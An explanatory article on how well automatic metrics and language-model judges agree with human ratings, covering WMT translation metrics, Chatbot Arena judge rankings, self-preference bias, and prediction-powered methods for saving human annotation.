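YiSi-1 ranked systems about as well as GPT-4.1 when the references were excellent, but it did much worse when they were mediocre. GPT-4.1 doesn't use references and was hardly affected. At the segment level, YiSi-1 led GPT-4.1 by about the same amount with good references (0.06) as with mediocre ones (0.07). Only three language pairs had mediocre references (Czech–German, English–Russian and English–Chinese), and YiSi-1 did very well on Czech–German, so other differences between the languages probably matter too.

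Two language pairs, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references. Language models had the highest system-level scores on these pairs, with GEMBA-v2 first at 0.764. TASER-Ref, run without a reference, had the highest segment-level score (0.528), ahead of MetricX-25 (0.514) and GEMBA-v2 (0.512). The two levels disagreed much less without the similarity metrics.

### How much of the remaining error is noise?

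Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' metric scores must be for the difference to be reliable. At the first threshold below, there is an 80% chance that the difference in metric scores is statistically significant. At the second, there is an 80% chance that human scores would also differ significantly.

| Metric | Significant for the metric | Significant for people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
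| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10.4 |

A gap of 1.5 points is enough for GPT-4.1 to separate two systems reliably by its own standard, but the gap must be about four times as large before people are likely to confirm which system is better. Scoring more segments with GPT-4.1 would lower the first threshold but do little to the second. Bias explains some of the distance between the thresholds, and noise in the human scores explains the rest, because a small human sample can miss a real difference.

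Human scores for single segments contained considerable noise. For 14 language pairs, WMT collected two independent human scores per translation. The second set arrived too late for a full comparison of people with metrics, but the organisers tested how well it identified "catastrophic" translations, those with fewer than 10 points in the first set. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were found. For each metric, they used the best possible threshold.

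| Translations from English into | Second human score | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

People agreed almost perfectly about Arabic and fairly well about Serbian and Bhojpuri, where whole systems often used the wrong dialect, script or language. They rarely agreed about Russian and Estonian, where such failures were scarce. (Flagging every Arabic translation would already score 76%, so the 84% is less impressive than it looks.)

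At each level, GPT-4.1 and YiSi-1 rank in the same order with either set of human scores. On seven of the language pairs (Czech into German and Ukrainian, and English into Arabic, Bhojpuri, Czech, Estonian and Icelandic), GPT-4.1 averaged 0.861 at the system level and YiSi-1 about 0.83 with either set. At the segment level, YiSi-1 beat GPT-4.1 on all seven pairs with both sets.

### WMT 2026

The organisers presented the next round of results in Budapest in October 2026. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings paper, whose subtitle indicates that small open models did well as metrics. The subtitle doesn't specify at which level, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 pattern held.

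Even an identical ranking would be hard to interpret, because the test changed in several ways. WMT (2026) showed annotators three translations of a source together, which should make their comparisons within a source more consistent. WMT also expanded the task to 21 language pairs and replaced references written from scratch with machine translations that people corrected or texts that programs generated and selected. A corrected machine translation still resembles the output of the system that drafted it, so YiSi-1 and chrF may score that system and similar ones too high.

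### Judges of chatbot answers

Outside translation, researchers often use a language model to decide which of two chatbot answers is better, and then rank the chatbots by their wins. Two studies from 2025, which Han and Kim summarise, found that how well a judge does on single verdicts can differ from how well it ranks systems. *JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues) compared the system rankings from 48 judge set-ups with a ranking based on human preferences. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues) varied the questions, the judge, the form of comparison and the way of combining verdicts.

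Many people have optimistically concluded from such work that judges can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank systems much as people do. Han and Kim tested this on Chatbot Arena data, registering their predictions before collecting the verdicts they would analyse. They predicted that the median judge's agreement with human votes would be low (a kappa below 0.6), but that the median Kendall correlation between the judges' system rankings and the human ranking would be above 0.8.

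The 4,000 comparisons, called battles, covered 33 pairs drawn from nine systems, with about 120 battles per pair. Each judge compared the answers in every battle twice, in opposite orders, and a changed choice counted as a tie. The fourth column below is a rough conversion from kappa, assuming that people chose the left and right answers equally often.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tied verdicts | Agreement when not tied | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
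|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 15% | 70% | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 18% | 69% | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 13% | 64% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 12% | 63% | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 22% | 54% | 0.167 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median τ was only 0.67. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.889 means the judge reversed two pairs, 0.667 means six, and 0.167 means 15. The median judge could have reversed no more than three pairs and still passed the threshold.

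The usual gap between the levels is still there. Flash-Lite agreed with about 70% of votes but put 94% of system pairs in the human order. Unlike at WMT, the judges that did best on single verdicts also did best on systems. This may not hold more generally, because there were only five judges.

Some of the shortfall in τ comes from systems that people could barely tell apart. Voters had a statistically significant preference in only 23 of the 33 pairs of systems compared directly. Among those 23, Opus had a significant preference in 17 pairs and matched the voters in 15 of them. Sonnet matched the voters in 17 of its 19 significant pairs, and Luna in only seven of 14.

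Han and Kim had planned to use six judges, but they dropped an open-weight model after seeing the results of the three Claude judges because they did not want to open another hosting account. The other five judges' scores included 0.167, 0.667 and 0.667, so even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median only to 0.778.

### One vote per battle

Each battle has only one user's vote, which makes the low kappa values hard to interpret. If 70% of users preferred one answer over the other in each battle, a judge that always picked the preferred answer would agree with only 70% of the votes, which gives a kappa of 0.4. A kappa of 0.22 could therefore come from a mediocre judge, or from a fairly good judge and voters with varied tastes.

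The same problem affects agreement among judges. In battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, Han and Kim found that all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, against the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, such as a preference for a certain style. But competent judges would also all disagree with a user who voted for an answer that most people would consider worse.

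According to Han and Kim, Chatbot Arena's team found something similar in 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 battles, and even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Averaging over battles reduces the noise in the votes, so the comparison of system rankings is easier to interpret. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite were wrong together on only one of the 23 system pairs with a clear human preference. This suggests that noise in the votes caused many of their shared disagreements with voters on single battles.

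The size of the judges' margins also supports this. On at least seven pairs, it took fewer Haiku verdicts than human votes to get the human order reliably, so Haiku's margins on those pairs must have been wider than the voters'. If Haiku's verdicts were copies of the votes with random mistakes, its margins would have been narrower.

### Why more verdicts did not rescue some judges

Luna, Opus and Sonnet each failed to reproduce the human order reliably on at least a quarter of the pairs, even with the largest samples. More verdicts help only if the judge prefers the same system as people do in the long run. The table gives the chance that a judge puts two systems in the human order, depending on how often it prefers the system that people prefer:

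| Judge's long-run win rate for that system | 25 verdicts | 100 verdicts | 400 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |
| 52% | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 45% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

A judge in the first row is noisy but unbiased, so 100 verdicts are enough. The middle row is a near-tie that would take about 1,700 verdicts to resolve, far more than the 100 in Han and Kim's largest samples. In the last row the judge is biased, so collecting more verdicts makes the wrong answer more likely.

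Asking the same judge about the same battle again would help even less. When Han and Kim had the judges evaluate 500 battles three times, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict each time in every battle, and even Luna did so in 81% of them. Most of a judge's mistakes on a given battle are therefore repeatable, and averaging them out requires new battles.

Rankings alone could not show whether the judges' errors were systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many mistakes as the real ones, but at random, and every real judge's τ fell within the simulated range. With nine systems, even random mistakes can produce a poor ranking. Comparing how judges and voters treated each company's systems gives better evidence of bias.

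### Do judges favour related models?

Han and Kim measured several preferences, including Luna's for Anthropic's systems. A positive number means that the judge favoured a company's systems more than voters did.

| Judge (developer) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.159 | −0.190 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.154 | −0.169 |
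| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.066 | −0.032 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.125 | −0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.105 | −0.062 |

Voters put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's three systems in the bottom three. Luna's strong preference for Anthropic's systems conflicted with this ranking, which is probably the main reason its τ was 0.167.

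Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured systems from their own developers. Flash-Lite's score for Google's systems was 0.193 above its average for the other companies, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, also favoured Google's systems, by 0.152 on the same calculation. Noise in the votes may explain most of both figures. If users prefer a system in 60% of battles because their tastes vary, a more consistent judge might prefer it in 80%, and would seem to favour it by 0.20 without any bias towards its developer.

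Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Vote noise can't explain why the two judges favoured Anthropic's systems, because a judge that reproduced the voters' preferences with less noise would have rated those systems lower. The higher ratings could reflect favouritism towards related models, but Luna, from a rival company, rated Anthropic's systems even more favourably. Opus and Sonnet may also apply different criteria from casual users, for example by giving more weight to correctness than to presentation.

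Other work does point to a preference for related models. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own outputs, and Chatbot Arena's team found that most of its 12 judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. Where such a preference exists, it acts like the bias of a metric that developers have tuned their systems to.

A common precaution is to repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim found that this raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90% on average, but only because the second judge filtered out many of Luna's errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other did not help. When Luna was one of the two judges, only eight of the 23 comparisons still produced a conclusion, and one of those was wrong.

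Combining all five judges by majority vote gave a τ of 0.778, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite achieved alone. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, and here three of the five had trouble with many of the same comparisons, which the other two got right. Identifying those two as the more reliable judges required the human votes.

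## Which level does each use of a metric require?

Whether a metric is good enough depends on its purpose. Dai and colleagues recommend a system-level correlation for deciding which summarisation system is better, a within-source correlation for picking the best of several summaries of one text, and a classification test for catching bad summaries. Metrics have other uses too, and a correlation that is informative for one can mislead about another:

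| Use | Informative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems of very different quality | Pairwise accuracy over systems | A low sentence-level correlation |
| Choosing between two close systems | Pairwise accuracy on equally close pairs | A correlation over a wide range of systems |
| Tuning a system during development | Agreement with people about earlier changes to that system | A correlation from systems that nobody tuned to the metric |
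| Choosing among candidate outputs | Within-source correlation | Pooled or system-level correlation |
| Deciding whether one output is good enough | Error rates at the threshold in use | Any correlation on its own |
| Saving human annotation | Correlation between score differences on the same source | System-level correlation |

### Ranking systems

When systems differ widely in quality, a low sentence-level correlation is no reason to reject a metric. The system-level test should count correctly ordered pairs of systems, because Pearson's r can be high even when the ranking is poor. On English–Chinese data from WMT 2023, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* reports a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.93 for prismSrc but a Kendall correlation of 0.11, which means the metric ordered about 55% of pairs correctly. Outliers probably explain the difference.

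A metric such as ROUGE-1 can do well overall but no better than chance on pairs of systems with close metric scores, so choosing between two close systems requires evidence from pairs that are equally close. A validation study should therefore report accuracy separately for small and large gaps in metric score, with the number of pairs in each group. Estimating an accuracy of 75% to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 independent pairs. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, and the closest fifth contains only 21, so a study usually has to combine several datasets.

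High agreement on single outputs can't replace this evidence. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which a judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose a language model that answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly judges two better models by comparing their answers with its own. The two models are right 90% and 95% of the time, and both get every question right that the judge does. The weaker model gives the same answer as the judge on 90% of the questions and the stronger one on only 85%, so the judge ranks the stronger model lower.

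Real models' mistakes don't overlap so neatly, but the example shows that agreement guarantees little. If a is the share of verdicts that a judge gets right, the judge's average for a model can be too high or too low by up to 1 − a. Only models whose true averages differ by more than 2(1 − a) are certain to be ranked correctly. For two models that differ by two percentage points, that requires more than 99% agreement.

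### Tuning during development

A developer who uses a metric to guide hundreds of small changes puts it under more strain than someone who uses it once to compare finished systems. In the DUC summarisation competitions, developers tuned systems until their ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, yet human ratings had hardly improved. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, recount this case and show how it can happen. They had people check answers from four question-answering systems and compared the verdicts with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference:

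| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 285 | 19 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.5 | 815 | 336 |

ROUGE-L ranked the systems well, but for one of them its correlation with human judgements of single answers was only 0.31. Of the answers with high ROUGE-L scores, 94% were correct, but so were 71% of those with low scores. A developer could therefore raise the score by rewording correct answers to resemble the references, without making the answers any better, or could fix wrong answers and see little change in the score.

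If people have compared earlier versions of the system, the developer can check how often the metric favoured the version that people preferred. This is the best evidence for this use, but the developer needs to repeat the check because each round of tuning favours changes that the metric over-rates.

### Scoring single outputs

If a metric is used to decide which outputs to publish, a validation study should report how many bad outputs pass and how many good ones fail, at a threshold chosen on separate data.

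A metric can correlate with ratings of a quality that it doesn't measure, because summaries that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. Dai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ernst and colleagues of metrics that compare a summary with a reference. On SummEval, these metrics correlated well with ratings of fluency and of consistency with the source. But they did not detect the change when the researchers put every verb into its dictionary form, which makes a summary ungrammatical, or replaced the people's names with different ones, which makes it false.

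For this reason, Dai and colleagues propose testing metrics in stages. A metric should first detect deliberate damage to human-written summaries. Researchers then compare its scores with existing human ratings of systems that vary in quality, and then with new ratings of the best current systems, which are probably similar in quality. The last stage tests whether the metric can reproduce human preferences between two summaries and identify specific problems.

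### What a validation study should report

A correlation is hard to interpret without the number of systems, the number of outputs per system, the grouping, the type of coefficient and the treatment of ties.

Every figure also needs a confidence interval, usually from the bootstrap. Resampling only the sources treats the systems as fixed, so the interval is too narrow for anyone who plans to use the metric on a new system. Resampling the systems as well gives a wider interval that accounts for variation between systems.

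The report should also include the range of quality, preferably as a list of the systems' average human scores. The list can reveal outliers and problems with the human data. Dai and colleagues mention a study by Gao and Wan in which crowdworkers rated 14 summarisation systems for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ranged only from 3.206 to 3.400, which Gao and Wan thought unrealistic. A metric's correlation with such averages would mean very little.

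Finally, a study should state who the raters were and what they saw. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that one language-model judge's scores on 1,600 SummEval summaries correlated at 0.55 with ratings by three experts and at 0.04 with ratings by five crowdworkers. Only the experts' ratings had gone through an adjudication round, so the gap may not reflect the raters' skill. Showing raters a reference summary can matter as much. In a 2023 study that Dai and colleagues cite, reference-based metrics generally correlated better with ratings from people who had seen a reference, and some of the correlations were negative when raters had not seen one.

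### Adjusting a human average with a metric

The method by which Chaganty and colleagues combine human scores with a metric's relies on control variates, a standard statistical technique for reducing the variance of an estimate. If the random sample that people rated happens to contain outputs that the metric rates above the system's average, the human average is probably a little too high as well, so the method lowers it:

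adjusted average = human average − α × metric average on the same sample

The metric's scores are first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the outputs. The weight α is the covariance between these rescaled scores and the human scores.

Two quantities determine the gain. One is ρ, the metric's correlation with the scores that outputs would get from infinitely many raters. The other is γ, the variance due to rater noise divided by the variance due to real differences in quality between outputs. The share of human judgements saved is:

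saving = ρ² / (1 + γ)

With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the saving is 12.5%. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can guarantee lower variance from the same information.

They tested the method on about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, using BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a measure of sentence similarity. It reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%. They estimate that with noiseless raters, the same metrics would have reduced the number needed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. For a perfect metric with real raters, they estimate a factor of 2.4 to 7.3. The upper figure must be too high, since their formula allows at most 3.8 for the least noisy ratings they collected. Their "perfect" metric was the average of the same two or three judgements it was supposed to predict, which would inflate the result.

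Better questions for raters could help as much as better metrics. Asking people to correct a summary and counting their edits gave a γ of 0.36, compared with 1.00 for asking them for an overall rating. But a corrected summary cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15. I estimate from the study's figures that correcting needs 37% fewer summaries than rating to reach the same precision relative to the real spread in quality, but still costs about two-thirds more.

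### Prediction-powered evaluation of two systems

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies the same idea to the difference between two systems, using a later version of the technique called prediction-powered inference. Both systems translate the same sources. For L of the sources, people score both translations, and for another U sources only the metric does. Let d be the human score difference between the two translations of a source, and f the metric's score difference. The estimate of the true difference is:

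estimate = λ × (mean f, unlabelled) + [(mean d, labelled) − λ × (mean f, labelled)]

The term before the plus sign is the metric's estimate from the unlabelled sources. The term in square brackets corrects that estimate using the labelled sources. The weight λ controls how much the metric counts and adjusts for differences in scale between metric and human scores.

Suppose human raters put system A 1 point ahead on the labelled sources. The metric puts A 3 points ahead on those sources but only 2 points ahead on the unlabelled ones, so A's lead on the labelled sources seems too large. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of A's lead is 0.5 × 2 + (1 − 0.5 × 3), or 0.5 points.

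Now suppose the metric over-rates A by another 5 points on every source. Its two averages become 8 and 7, and the estimate is 0.5 × 7 + (1 − 0.5 × 8), which is still 0.5. The bias cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The bias can also vary between sources, provided people label a random sample. The metric's expected average difference is then the same in both sets, so it cancels in expectation and leaves the true human difference.

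The saving follows from the variance. The labelled and unlabelled sources are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = λ²V(f)/U + [V(d) − 2λC + λ²V(f)]/L

V(d) and V(f) are the variances of the differences across sources, and C is their covariance. The variance is lowest when λ = C / [V(f)(1 + L/U)]. Substituting this value, and writing r for the correlation between d and f, gives:

variance = V(d)/L × [1 − r² × U/(L + U)]

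With human scores alone, the variance would be V(d)/L, so the metric reduces it by a fraction r² × U/(L + U). If r = 0.5, L = 200 and U = 1,800, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. The 200 labelled sources then give as precise an estimate as 258 would without the metric, though the confidence interval is only 12% narrower.

### Why a biased metric can save more

The correlation r is a sentence-level one, calculated for one pair of systems at a time. The two metrics from the variance model show how far this can change the choice of metric for comparing systems. If different systems' errors on the same source are unrelated, r is 4/24 for the unbiased metric and 16/24 for the biased one. The typical errors in the estimated difference between two systems, in points, are:

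| | Metric alone, 2,000 sources | Human scores alone, 200 sources | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased metric, c = 4 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Biased metric, c = 16 | 1.42 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The biased metric is much worse than the unbiased one when used alone, but more useful once human scores have removed its bias. The unbiased metric adds almost nothing to the human scores, although it would have been more accurate without them. The method has this drawback because it never relies on a metric being unbiased. Without human scores, however, nobody could tell which metric to trust.

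### Savings on WMT data

The researchers tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 1,098 to 1,955 sources. They treated the difference in human scores over a full dataset as the true difference. Then they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 labelled sources and 800 unlabelled ones, and checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true difference. Intervals from the language-model metric GEMBA alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined human and metric scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

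To compare metrics, they introduced the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR), which is r² averaged over all pairs of systems. It estimates the share of human annotation that a metric saves when there are many more unlabelled sources than labelled ones. In this table, BLEU's system score is the average of its sentence scores:

| Dataset | Best metric | Its PPSR | BLEU's PPSR | BLEU's system-level Pearson |
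|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% | 0.69 |
| English–Russian 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| Chinese–English 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 0.66 |
| English–Chinese 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% | 0.76 |
| Japanese–English 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% | 0.94 |
| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 0.90 |

BLEU saves less than 2% of the annotation, despite a system-level correlation of 0.94 on Japanese–English that would persuade many people to use it. The best metrics save 9% to 19%, so the example above is optimistic in assuming an r of 0.5, which would save up to 25%.

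Metrics are worse at predicting the difference between two systems' scores than at predicting the scores themselves. Averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation between metric and human scores within a system was 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the dataset, while the correlation between metric and human score differences was 0.17 to 0.25. Part of the within-system correlation probably arises because difficult sources lower both metric and human scores, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes that shared effect.

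PPSR tracks real savings well. Its correlations with the number of labels each metric saved in reaching an 80% chance of detecting a difference ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It also separates metrics more clearly than system-level measures do. On English–German, it found significant differences in 412 of 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy. But it can't replace those measures for someone who plans to use a metric without human scores, because it squares the correlation and so gives a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation the same credit as one that just as consistently prefers the better one.

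Having people score both systems on the same sources often reduces variance more than using any metric does. Using different sources for each system would have raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181% on average. On five of the six datasets, this effect is larger than the best metric's.

### Limits on the saving

The method reduces the number of human labels needed but still requires some, and using very few can produce too many false positives. In simulations with 20 labelled sources, the standard significance test gave false positives up to 12% of the time instead of 5%, because its estimates of λ and the variances were based on so little data. A permutation test stayed close to 5%.

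The labelled sources must also be a fair sample. If people label only the outputs that look suspicious, the metric's bias may differ between the two sets and no longer cancel. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most such methods assume that earlier results don't influence what people label next, though some recent ones allow it. The estimate is unbiased only relative to the judgements of the raters who supplied the labels, so if they prefer literal translations, the estimate will favour those too.

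Unlabelled outputs can also cost money, because a reference-based metric needs a human translation of every extra source. Those translations may cost more than the ratings they save. Reference-free metrics such as COMETKiwi avoid this expense.

Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for language-model judges. If outputs are either right or wrong, and the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

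An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the judge and the model each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and never miss the same question. The judge then marks the model wrong on 20% of the questions, and half of those verdicts are mistakes. The squared correlation between verdicts and truth is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. This figure approaches 50% as both become more accurate. At 90% accuracy, it falls to 39% if their mistakes are independent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the judge never finds an error and saves no labels.

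This limit matters most for the newest models, since a judge clearly better than them may not exist. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, judges saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The proof concerns one model's score rather than the difference between two, and a weaker version covers judges that give graded scores, so it doesn't carry over directly to translation. The best translation metrics on the WMT data save less than a fifth of the labels anyway.
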